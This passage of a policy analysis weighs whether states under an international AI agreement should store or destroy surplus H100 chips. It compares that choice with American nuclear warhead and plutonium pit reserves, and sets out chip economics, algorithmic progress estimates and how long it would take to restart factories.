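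Sale prices are harder to find. SMM reports that one seller in China was asking 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server in September 2026, when the highest monthly rent in the Shanghai region was 85,000 yuan. At that rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, before paying for electricity, and so would have to expect a model already several years old to keep earning money for more than three more years. SMM warns against reading much into a single quote, and American export controls make H100s scarce in China.

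None of these prices reflects an agreement to limit AI, which would reduce demand for chips and perhaps also the supply of better ones.

### When does the power bill exceed the earnings?

Kshirsagar argues that a chip's resale value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than people will pay for its output. He also claims that by December 2025 chip rental prices had already fallen to running costs plus a small margin, but a rough calculation suggests that they were still well above that level.

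An H100 can draw about 700 watts, according to Compute Law Blog. If its share of the server and network adds 50 percent, and cooling and other building losses add another 30 percent, the total is 0.7 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 1.37 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 11 cents an hour, about a twentieth of the $2.10 that Silicon Data reported. Even at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost only 27 cents an hour.

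Owners also pay other running costs, such as staff, repairs and the building. If these add 30 cents an hour, the total is 41 cents, still a small part of the rent. This total excludes the purchase price, so an owner who borrowed heavily to buy H100s could be losing money at $2.10 an hour and still be right to keep them running.

If rents resumed falling at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the number of years until an H100 stopped covering its running costs would be:

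t = log<sub>10</sub>(rent / running cost) / 0.14

| Starting rent | Electricity only (11 cents) | All running costs (41 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (October 2025) | 8.5 years | 4.4 years |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | 9.5 years | 5.4 years |

Under the less favorable cost assumption, an H100 would be worth running until 2030 or 2031, when the oldest ones would be about eight years old. The cloud companies retired earlier models after seven to nine years, which fits this estimate fairly well.

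A glut of new chips could make old ones not worth running much sooner. When anyone can get a new chip, customers will pay no more for an old chip's work than the same work would cost on a new one. Suppose a new chip costs $2 an hour in total, including its purchase price, and does five times as much work as an H100. An hour of H100 output is then worth 40 cents, and the owner has little reason to keep running it. Kshirsagar also cites a Silicon Data index on which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient. If a new chip did 25 times as much work for $2, an hour of H100 output would be worth 8 cents, less than the cost of the electricity it uses.

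H100s rented for far more than that in 2026 because buyers could not get enough new chips. SemiAnalysis wrote in the spring that customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. A large increase in the supply of new chips, or a fall in demand for AI, could push rents back toward the cost of electricity within a year or two.

Where power is limited, an old chip can also be not worth running even if its rent covers its power bill, because a newer chip could earn more from the same power. In August 2026, Nvidia's B200 rented for about $5.65 an hour. If it draws 1 kilowatt and the H100 draws 0.7, the B200 earns $5.65 per kilowatt each hour and the H100, at $3 an hour, earns $4.29. That is a difference of about $11,900 per kilowatt each year. If a B200 costs $40,000, it would take more than three years to pay for itself by replacing H100s, so owners had little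 reason to replace them quickly.

Storing an H100 means giving up about $17,000 a year in rent at the March 2026 price, after subtracting the running costs that storage avoids. A chip with no lawful use under an agreement would earn no rent, so storing it would cost the owner only the space and the inspections.

The break-even point matters much less to a government that takes chips out of storage because an agreement has collapsed. Such a government could find it well worth running chips that are worthless to a cloud company. On these assumptions, the electricity to run 100,000 H100s for a year would cost about $96 million, about a tenth of the most that the American warhead reserve is likely to cost each year on the central estimate.

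## What could old AI chips still do after years in storage?

An H100 performs as many calculations per second after years in storage as it did before. Its price may have collapsed because buyers compare it with newer chips, but a government that wants to train a model mainly needs computing power. After five years in storage, a large cluster could still train a powerful AI model, and better software would probably let it train a better one than it could have when new. How it would compare with a rival's cluster depends mostly on whether anyone had kept making chips.

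### 100,000 H100s

Suppose a state stores 100,000 H100s. Each has a theoretical speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and a large training job might achieve 40 percent of that, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. The whole cluster then performs:

100,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run of that length comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The cluster would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above which the MIRI draft would ban training, in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. (The earlier figure of less than three hours assumed faster eight-bit arithmetic and 50 percent use.)

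Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The stored cluster could perform that many operations in 28 hours.

The cluster could also run models that have already been trained. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (MIRI, 2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of a top open model (the numbers that make up the trained model) take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each can hold a copy. The cluster could run about 6,250 copies at once, and each could serve many users. Its owner would need to have saved the weights, which fit on a single drive.

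Physical aging hardly changes these figures. If 1 percent of the chips failed each year, about 95,000 would be left after five years, and the 100-day run would take 105 days.

The cluster's capacity relative to others can change much faster. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the largest in May 2026 had 760,000. If a state had stored 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and every chip still ran as fast as before, its cluster would have matched the largest data center at first but had only 13 percent of the capacity of the largest less than two years later.

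### Better software for the same chips

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. The usual name for this is algorithmic progress, though it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth as much as a larger run would have been at the start:

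effective compute = C × g<sup>t</sup>

With g = 3 and t = 5, the multiplier is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. The reserve's 100-day run would still perform 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it could produce a model that would have taken 8.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations with the old methods. Alternatively, the owner could match the result of the original run in about ten hours with all the chips, or in 100 days with only 412 of them.

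Estimates of g differ a lot. The most common, about 3 a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers. They used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how performance depended on model size, training data and time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need about 1,000 in 2024.

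The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, calls this "clearly false". It reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. If it were nine times slower, five years would multiply what the chips can do by only about 1.8.

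Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 a year. They combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and related it to training compute like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one set of methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. The three families gave very different values of k, and the estimate of this factor could be anything from 1 to 50.

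The highest figures come from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, it used models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The post predicted a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

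Fitting lines to a few models can produce strange results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that if this rate continued for a full year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million. Its own guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

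| Estimate | Factor per year | Gain on the same chips after five years |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 paper | 3 | 243 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 7,776 |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10 | 100,000 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 16 | 1 million |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 60 | 780 million |

The bottom of the last column is only a rough guide, because small differences in an uncertain yearly rate become enormous after five years. The 16 and 60 also measure something narrower than the other figures do, which is how fast developers catch up with a level of performance that somebody has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Because distillation requires a better model,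 it could help a state that reopened its reserve catch up with the leaders but not overtake them.

A factor of 3 is therefore a fairly cautious choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates, a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 that researchers derived from falling prices.

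### When the multiplication fails

The factor of 243 assumes that every improvement works as well on the stored cluster as on the clusters where developers measured it. Some improvements may help only in ever larger training runs, but the stored cluster stays the same size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without particular inventions to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. All the tested inventions together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although their separate effects multiply to 21.7. After adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold for small runs between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 paper had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

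They traced most of the difference to inventions that save more compute as training runs get larger. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of quality, but only 1/29 to reach a higher one. So the apparently steady progress in algorithms may partly come from developers using the same few inventions on bigger and bigger clusters.

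A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, which would give the reserve a factor of 8 over five years instead of 243. This is probably too pessimistic for 100,000 chips, since it describes very small training runs. If somebody invented a successor to the Transformer while the chips were in storage, the reserve would be large enough to get much of the benefit straight away, but otherwise it might get only the small improvements. The evidence isn't strong either way, because Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large.

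Improvements can also depend on newer hardware. The H100 has circuits for calculating with eight-bit numbers, while Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which is faster. H100s would not benefit from a method that doubles training speed by using four-bit arithmetic. If methods like this accounted for a factor of 4 out of the 243, the reserve would gain only a factor of about 61.

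Data is less of a problem, because old chips can use new training data as easily as new chips can. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data. But a government that has been out of AI development for five years may not have that data.

### Four ways the next five years could go

Suppose the state stored its 100,000 H100s in mid-2026, when the best rival cluster had 760,000 H100-equivalents. If chip production continues, the rival's cluster might grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate at which the industry's quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Or it might double every seven months, as the record for the largest site has, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year. Over five years, the cluster would grow about 98 times larger at the first rate and 380 times larger at the second. Growth could easily slow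 down, but the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for a Meta site at the start of 2028 fall between the two extrapolations for that date.

The table assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year if they improve at all, and that the reserve's owner can use the same methods as the rival.

| Chips | Algorithms | What the reserve's 100-day run is worth, in 2026 terms | Reserve as a share of the best rival cluster |
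|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues | Progress continues | 8.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 0.03–0.13% |
| Progress continues | Frozen | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 0.03–0.13% |
| Frozen | Progress continues | 8.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 13% |
| Frozen | Frozen | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 13% |

Stored chips can do more as algorithms improve, but they fall behind a rival's chips if the rival keeps producing new ones. The reserve's owner benefits most if chip production is frozen while research continues, because the stored chips then become far more capable without falling behind.

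A share of 0.13 percent sounds like a reason to throw the chips away, but capability rises much more slowly than compute. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, a rival with R times as much compute and the same methods gets a capability score that is higher by:

gap = 0.168 × ln(R)

If the rival has 740 times as much compute, which corresponds to the 0.13 percent, the gap is about 1.1 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65). The best models have been improving by 0.55 points a year, so the reserve could train a model about two years behind the leader's, or about two and a half years behind with the other growth rate. If chips are frozen, the compute ratio stays at 7.6 and the gap is only 0.34 points, or about seven months at the same pace.

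These numbers come from a formula based on much smaller differences in compute, so they could be well off. They also cover only the quality of the best model each side can train. A rival with 740 times as much compute could run about 740 times as many copies of a model, which might matter more in a conflict than having a slightly better one. Still, a side two years behind would have some AI capability, and you couldn't tell that from the price of its chips.

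Secrecy could leave the reserve's owner much further behind. If the rival kept five years of algorithmic progress to itself, the owner would have to train with the old methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 points a year at fixed compute, so the owner would miss about 1.5 points in five years. Adding the smaller of the two compute gaps would put the owner almost five years behind.

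### What a production freeze would stop

Old chips become obsolete partly because new chips are better and partly because there are many more of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which compounds to about 3.7 over five years. If the rival's cluster grows 98-fold in that time, the remaining factor of 26 has to come from spending more on chips.

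According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs (AI chips that Google designs) with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is 20 times the capacity of a reserve of 100,000 H100s.

An agreement that banned better designs but let factories keep making existing ones would therefore do little to protect the reserve's relative strength, because the rival could still buy 26 times as many chips. A complete production freeze would stop both processes, and a stored H100 would stay about as competitive as it was when the freeze began. No such freeze has ever happened, so this is an inference from what causes obsolescence.

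The reserve's share might even rise slightly, since chips in use probably fail faster than chips in storage. If the rival lost 3 percent of its working chips a year and couldn't replace them, while the reserve lost 1 percent a year, the reserve's share would rise from 13 to about 15 percent after five years.

Even under a freeze, the rival could enlarge its best cluster by combining chips it already had. In May 2026, for example, joining the 760,000 H100-equivalents at the largest site with the 510,000 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have reduced the reserve's share to about 8 percent. The reserve would also fall behind if the rival had a secret factory or a long head start in using newer software.

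It is less clear whether algorithms would keep improving under a production freeze. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past inventions and estimates how many developers could have made with limited hardware. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found gains of up to 3.5 times from inventions that work without extra compute, but the most important inventions needed more compute. Research would probably continue under a freeze but improve algorithms by less than a factor of 3 a year, especially if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the importance of scale.

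Progress at that rate would be a serious problem for the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors need to watch would shrink by a factor of 3 each year. Their draft requires monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. After five years, about 0.07 of an H100 would provide the same capability, which is less than a PC with a powerful gaming graphics card has. So they want to restrict some AI research too, and think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

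If research did continue, a stored cluster would become more useful to its owner each year, which would increasingly worry everyone else. Even a government that doesn't follow the research closely could see the appeal of keeping one. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep unmonitored AI capabilities after it takes effect.

### Memory, connections and electricity

A FLOP count leaves out several things that could limit an old cluster. Memory is probably the least serious of these for training. One common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), so a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 160 terabytes, plus working space. The 100,000 H100s have 8,000 terabytes in total.

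That memory is spread over 12,500 servers, though, and the chips have to exchange data constantly. An H100 can send data to the other seven chips in its server about nine times as fast as to chips elsewhere in a typical cluster. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips at the higher speed. As models get larger, or as developers design them for the newer racks, H100s may spend more time waiting for data. If this cut them from 40 to 20 percent of their theoretical speed, the 100-day run would still total 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 170 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

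Slow connections matter less for running finished models, because each copy needs only a couple of servers, though they could become more important for future models too large to fit on two.

Electricity could delay a restart more than either. At the 1.37 kilowatts per H100 estimated earlier, which includes cooling, the cluster needs about 137 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site had about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware in November 2026. Without cooling, the reserve needs 105 megawatts, about a tenth of that, so a large country could supply it, but it might not be able to do so quickly if another user had taken over the old site's power connection.

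In a country short of electricity, the stored chips would also have to compete for power with newer chips that do more work with the same amount. A production freeze would prevent a new generation of chips, but Blackwell and other chips already made would still be more efficient than the stored ones.

### Training on older and restricted chips

The closest thing to a test of the stored-chip argument is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Epoch AI reports that they used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Comparing them with other GPT models gives a rate of improvement of 2 to 5 times a year, or 32 to 3,125 times over five years. One test is a narrow basis for this estimate, and OpenAI trained the newer model on newer chips. But the comparison does show that five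 years of improvements in software and data can produce a much better model with the same amount of compute.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. In early 2025, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. The reserve would contain about fifty times as many chips, with better connections. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped, in which case the result depended partly on learning from somebody else's better model. The H800s were also less than two years old, so this case is better evidence about slow connections than about age.

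Google was still using some of its seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity in late 2025, according to analysts whom Ma cites. They were discussing running models, not training them. Colossus 1, which held the size record in September 2024, was still in use in 2026, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Such a site can be valuable for running models even if its owner prefers to train new ones elsewhere.

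A more recent case comes from China, where export controls limit access to Nvidia's best chips. Huawei has built a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in November 2026 that it had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site by computing power. Epoch AI's projections for Colossus 2 in 2026 range from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to the 1.4 million in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which would give Horinger roughly 77,000 to 98,000. The estimate doesn't show what Huawei has trained there. But Huawei, with no access to the best chips, thought it worth building a cluster slightly smaller than the example reserve, even when Colossus 2 had about fourteen times the capacity.

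## How quickly could new production replace a destroyed reserve?

Making new plutonium pits for 1,000 warheads would take more than twelve years at the planned American rate. Chip factories now produce the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in a few days. But an agreement to limit AI might well close those factories or cap their output, and a government that had destroyed its chips could then wait years for new ones.

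### A factory instead of a reserve

The United States has relied on stored warheads to back up its arsenal since production ended in 1991. The Department of Defense handbook also allows for combining a reserve with a working production line.

A production line can do part of a reserve's job. Suppose a government wants to be able to add N warheads within W years of a crisis. If its factories take s years to get going and then make P warheads a year, the number it has to keep in storage is:

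R = N − P × (W − s)

Suppose the government wants 1,000 extra warheads within five years. A production line already making 80 a year would supply 400 of them, so the government would have to store the other 600. If the line made 1,000 a year, the government would not need to store any for this purpose. If the factories took five years to start, it would have to store all 1,000.

Stated American policy has followed this reasoning. According to Scheber, the Pentagon's 2001 Nuclear Posture Review called for deep cuts in deployed warheads and a significant reduction in the whole stockpile. To compensate, the country was to have factories within a decade that could resume warhead production if necessary. The stockpile shrank, but the 2018 review found that the country was still far from having such factories. In 2008, the secretaries of defense and energy had written that the United States was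 the only nuclear power recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that could not make a new warhead. Scheber thought this was still true in August 2025.

Scheber proposes building the factories faster. But the same history supports an objection to relying on them, because the cuts can happen on schedule while the factories open decades late. Production is also too slow for some emergencies. If a fault disabled a deployed type of warhead, the military would want replacements within weeks or months.

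Rivals might also find a factory more worrying than a reserve, because a reserve of 1,000 warheads can add only 1,000, while a factory can keep producing them. Scheber wants the country to be able to make more than 80 pits a year and sees that capacity as a hedge in itself. Opponents see the planned factories as part of a new arms race, as the Common Dreams opinion article *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026) argues.

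### Eighty pits a year

American law requires the capacity to make at least 80 pits a year by 2030. The plan is for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico to make 30 and a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make 50.

Los Alamos made its first pit of stockpile quality for the W87-1 warhead in October 2024. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*. His goal was 100 pits during the Trump administration, an average of 25 a year over a four-year term. Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives* reports that the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, claimed it had exceeded all its production objectives but would not give the exact number of pits, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to making 30 a year. An NNSA official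 promised the capacity to make 30 a year by 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Savannah River pit facility design 90% complete in 2026, NNSA exec says*. The target had been 2026 when the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the government, reviewed the plans in 2019.

The Savannah River plant is further behind. On October 15, 2026, the Department of Energy approved its main building's cost and schedule and authorized full construction, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The approved cost is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is more than twice the top of the $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion range that NNSA (2021) estimated for the whole project. A federal audit from February put the start of operations at 2035, according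 to a summary by the campaign group SRS Watch, *GAO* (2026).

Wright also spoke of 80 pits a year by 2030. With Savannah River unavailable until 2035, Los Alamos would have to make nearly all of them, at more than twice the rate in its plan. The 2019 review had concluded that no available option would reach 80 a year by 2030.

GAO found that, as of April 2026, NNSA still had no estimate of pit production's lifetime cost that met GAO's standards. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) estimated the combined cost of all 28 of NNSA's major construction projects at more than $30 billion, eight months before the agency approved $23.5 billion for one building.

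These rates give the following times for 1,000 pits.

| Production rate | Time to make 1,000 pits |
|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 a year (the height of the Cold War) | 6–12 months |
| 80 a year (both sites at the planned rate) | 12.5 years |
| 30 a year (Los Alamos alone) | 33 years |

On the current schedule, replacing 1,000 pits would take longer than 12.5 years because the factories are not ready. If Los Alamos makes 30 pits a year from the start of 2028, it will have made 210 by the start of 2035. If Savannah River then adds 50 a year from its first day, the remaining 790 will take almost ten years, until late 2044. Even that date assumes that every new pit goes to the reserve, but Los Alamos is making pits for the W87-1, which will go on land-based missiles.

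### Keeping the old pits

A government may not need new pits to rebuild a dismantled warhead, because taking a warhead apart doesn't destroy its pit. According to Common Dreams, the Pantex Plant holds more than 15,000 pits, of which over 5,000 are suitable for the strategic reserve. The article argues against making new pits and doesn't explain how anyone judged the 5,000 suitable. But if even a fifth of those 5,000 worked in an existing design, the government would already have pits for 1,000 warheads.

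The rest of the warhead would then limit how quickly replacements could be built. At the rate NNSA refurbished weapons in 2023, 1,000 warheads would take about five years. Rebuilding them would probably take longer, because a refurbished warhead keeps some parts that a rebuilt one might need new.

The second stage contains uranium and lithium, and the United States still processes weapons uranium in a building from 1945. GAO reported in September 2025 that the building's replacement was nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years late, with full operations due to begin in 2034. The old building still works, and in the 1990s the plant made new second stages for a warhead type that remains in the stockpile.

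Replacing a destroyed warhead could take five years or nearly twenty, depending on what its owner did with the pit. States that wanted the destruction to be hard to reverse would also have to agree on what to do with the plutonium.

### What chip factories make now

Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, those chips alone could replace the example reserve of 100,000 H100s every four and a half days. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the replacements would cost $3.1 billion, much less than the Savannah River building.

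Nvidia almost certainly ships more computing capacity than Broadcom, so world output must be over 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter. The calculations below use a guess of 6 million a quarter, or 24 million a year.

The installed stock is all the chips that owners have bought and not yet thrown away. Its size follows roughly from the growth in quarterly output, which has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If output grows by a factor g each year for long enough, and few chips are retired, the stock S is related to the latest quarter's output F like this:

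S = F / (1 − g<sup>−1/4</sup>)

With g = 2.5, the stock is 4.9 times the latest quarter's output. Assuming output of 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the stock is about 29 million, but the ratio doesn't depend on that assumption. If every AI chip in the world disappeared, factories could replace them all in about 15 months at their latest pace.

A stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year doubles about every nine months. This shrinks the share of old chips fast. If the stock doubles every d months, the chips that are more than t years old make up this share of it:

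share = 2<sup>−12t/d</sup>

| Age of chips | Stock doubles every nine months | Stock doubles every two years | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 40% | 71% | 100% |
| Over 2 years | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| Over 3 years | 6% | 35% | 100% |
| Over 5 years | 1% | 18% | 100% |

The first column assumes the present boom lasts another five years, which it may not. If it did, a state that destroyed all its AI chips today but kept buying at the industry's pace would own only about 1 percent less computing capacity in five years than if it had kept them. The loss would matter mainly in the first year or two. If there were no new chips, the state would still have none after five years.

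### Who could buy the replacements

World chip output can help a government replace a destroyed reserve only if the government can obtain the chips. When customers have booked new capacity months ahead, as they had in early 2026, a government that needs chips quickly has to outbid them or seize their orders. The United States could probably do this, since Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are American companies.

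Other countries would find it harder. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and it relies on optics from the German company Zeiss. Intel and Samsung are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's best manufacturer, SMIC, is further behind. American export controls already limit what China can buy, and the United States would be unlikely to loosen them after an agreement with China collapsed.

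If the United States and China each promised to destroy 100,000 H100s, China would have more trouble replacing them. American buyers could replace theirs with a few days of world output, while China would depend on its own factories or on smuggling. China therefore has a better reason than the United States to insist on storing the chips instead of destroying them, even though the two countries' chips are identical.

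### Restarting a closed chip factory

An agreement to limit AI might stop chip production altogether. The time needed to restart it would depend on which factories had closed, because an AI chip passes through several kinds of factory.

1. A chip factory prints the processor onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and hundreds of other tools. A wafer spends roughly three months or more in the factory.
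2. A memory maker stacks thin memory chips on top of each other to make high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do this on a large scale for the leading AI chips.
3. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base that connects them.
4. Another company builds the finished package into a server.

A ban on AI chips alone would leave much of the chip supply chain working. TSMC uses the same kinds of factory to make phone and laptop processors, so its lithography machines would keep running and its engineers would stay in practice. To make AI processors again, TSMC would need the old design and its masks (the stencils for printing each layer), followed by a few months of ordinary production. Memory makers would also keep making ordinary memory.

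The lines for stacking memory and for advanced packaging would be affected most, because they are used mainly for AI. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of Nvidia's AI chips on a lack of packaging capacity and expected TSMC to need about a year and a half to catch up. TSMC was then expanding working lines, with trained staff and strong demand. Reopening lines that had been shut for years might take about as long, or longer if their owners had sold the equipment.

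The only real evidence on how fast advanced chip factories could restart after closing comes from short stoppages. A winter storm forced Samsung to shut its plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, and production took about six weeks to return to normal. The next month, a fire stopped production at a plant of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas for about four weeks, and output took about three months to recover fully. Both plants mostly made less advanced chips, and both had staff and suppliers waiting to get back to work.

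No advanced chip factory seems to have reopened after being closed for five years. The machines need clean air, very pure water and regular servicing by their makers' technicians. A government could pay for this while a factory stood idle, much as it pays to maintain inactive warheads, but it would be expensive and the engineers would get no practice.

Building a chip factory on an empty site takes years even in good conditions. TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. It could order machines from suppliers that were already making them. If ASML had also stopped making lithography machines, someone would first have to restart ASML and its suppliers. Nobody has tried this, so any figure for the delay would be a guess.

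### What the pit factory shows about lost skills

The American experience with pits shows that reopening a closed factory elsewhere can be difficult. After the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado shut in 1989, the Department of Energy moved some of its equipment to Los Alamos. According to Scheber, the welding machines could not produce acceptable welds there, even though they were doing the same tasks with some of the same operators. Engineers eventually traced the problem to the difference in air pressure between central Colorado and the mountains of New Mexico. Los Alamos later made 31 pits for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, only about six a year.

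Chipmaking also depends on knowledge that no single employee has, and a small change in conditions can ruin a batch. If TSMC's teams were disbanded for ten years, their written instructions would probably not be enough to restore the old quality immediately. South Carolina Public Radio (2026) reports that NNSA is spending $1.4 billion on a replica of the Savannah River plant, without nuclear material, so operators can practice before the real plant opens.

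The delay for chips should still be much shorter than the 37 years since Rocky Flats closed. Pit factories handle a radioactive and toxic metal and have only one customer, and the need for them was not urgent for long periods after the Cold War. A government restarting chip production because a rival was building dangerous AI would be in more of a hurry, and companies could expect to sell the chips.

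### A cap instead of a closure

A cap on production would keep the factories running and their workers skilled. Suppose an agreement allowed 1 percent of the assumed current output, or 240,000 H100-equivalents a year, perhaps to replace failed chips. A country that received all of it could rebuild a reserve of 100,000 in five months without any increase in production.

Replacing many millions of chips would require the factories to expand. If output starts at P a year and grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to make N chips is:

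T = ln(1 + N × ln(g) / P) / ln(g)

With P = 240,000, N = 10 million and g = 2.5, this comes to four years. Growth could be faster if the factories had spare machines or could switch over from making phone chips.

The next table lists these cases. The first two rows suppose that one buyer gets all of the assumed world output of 24 million a year. The last two rows are rough judgments based on the restart and construction times above.

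| State of the factories | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Running at today's rate | A few days of output | 5 months |
| Capped at 1%, then growing 2.5-fold a year | 4 months | 4 years |
| AI production closed, phone chips continuing | 1–2 years | 2–3 years |
| Advanced factories dismantled | At least 4 years | Longer |

A state can therefore replace destroyed chips quickly if the factories are still running and the countries that control them are willing to sell to it. A small reserve would also be fairly easy to replace under a cap. Replacing the chips would be much harder if the factories had closed, and hardest for a country that had never had any of its own.

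A production freeze would largely stop stored chips from becoming obsolete, and it would also remove the quickest way to replace them. The argument for destroying chips is therefore weaker under the strictest agreements. A government that destroyed its chips under a freeze would lose hardware that had kept most of its value and that it could not replace for years. It might reasonably ask to keep a working chip factory under inspection instead, but the other parties could object that a factory is a bigger threat than a warehouse of old H100s.

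## Does rapid obsolescence make destroying chips easier to accept?

Rapid obsolescence means an owner loses less by destroying chips, but it also gives a rival less reason to insist on their destruction. None of the main proposals for limiting AI relies on the argument that obsolescence makes destruction easier to accept. If chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year, a state could get most of the benefit of a reserve by storing them for five years and then destroying them. Under a production freeze, chips would lose so little value that the argument would mostly no longer apply.

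### What current proposals do with surplus chips

The MIRI draft would leave most chips intact and gather them where inspectors can monitor them. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the only other feasible option at present is to destroy every existing chip, because today's chips lack the security features needed for remote monitoring. Its treaty text would require chips to stay off if inspectors can't verify how they are used.

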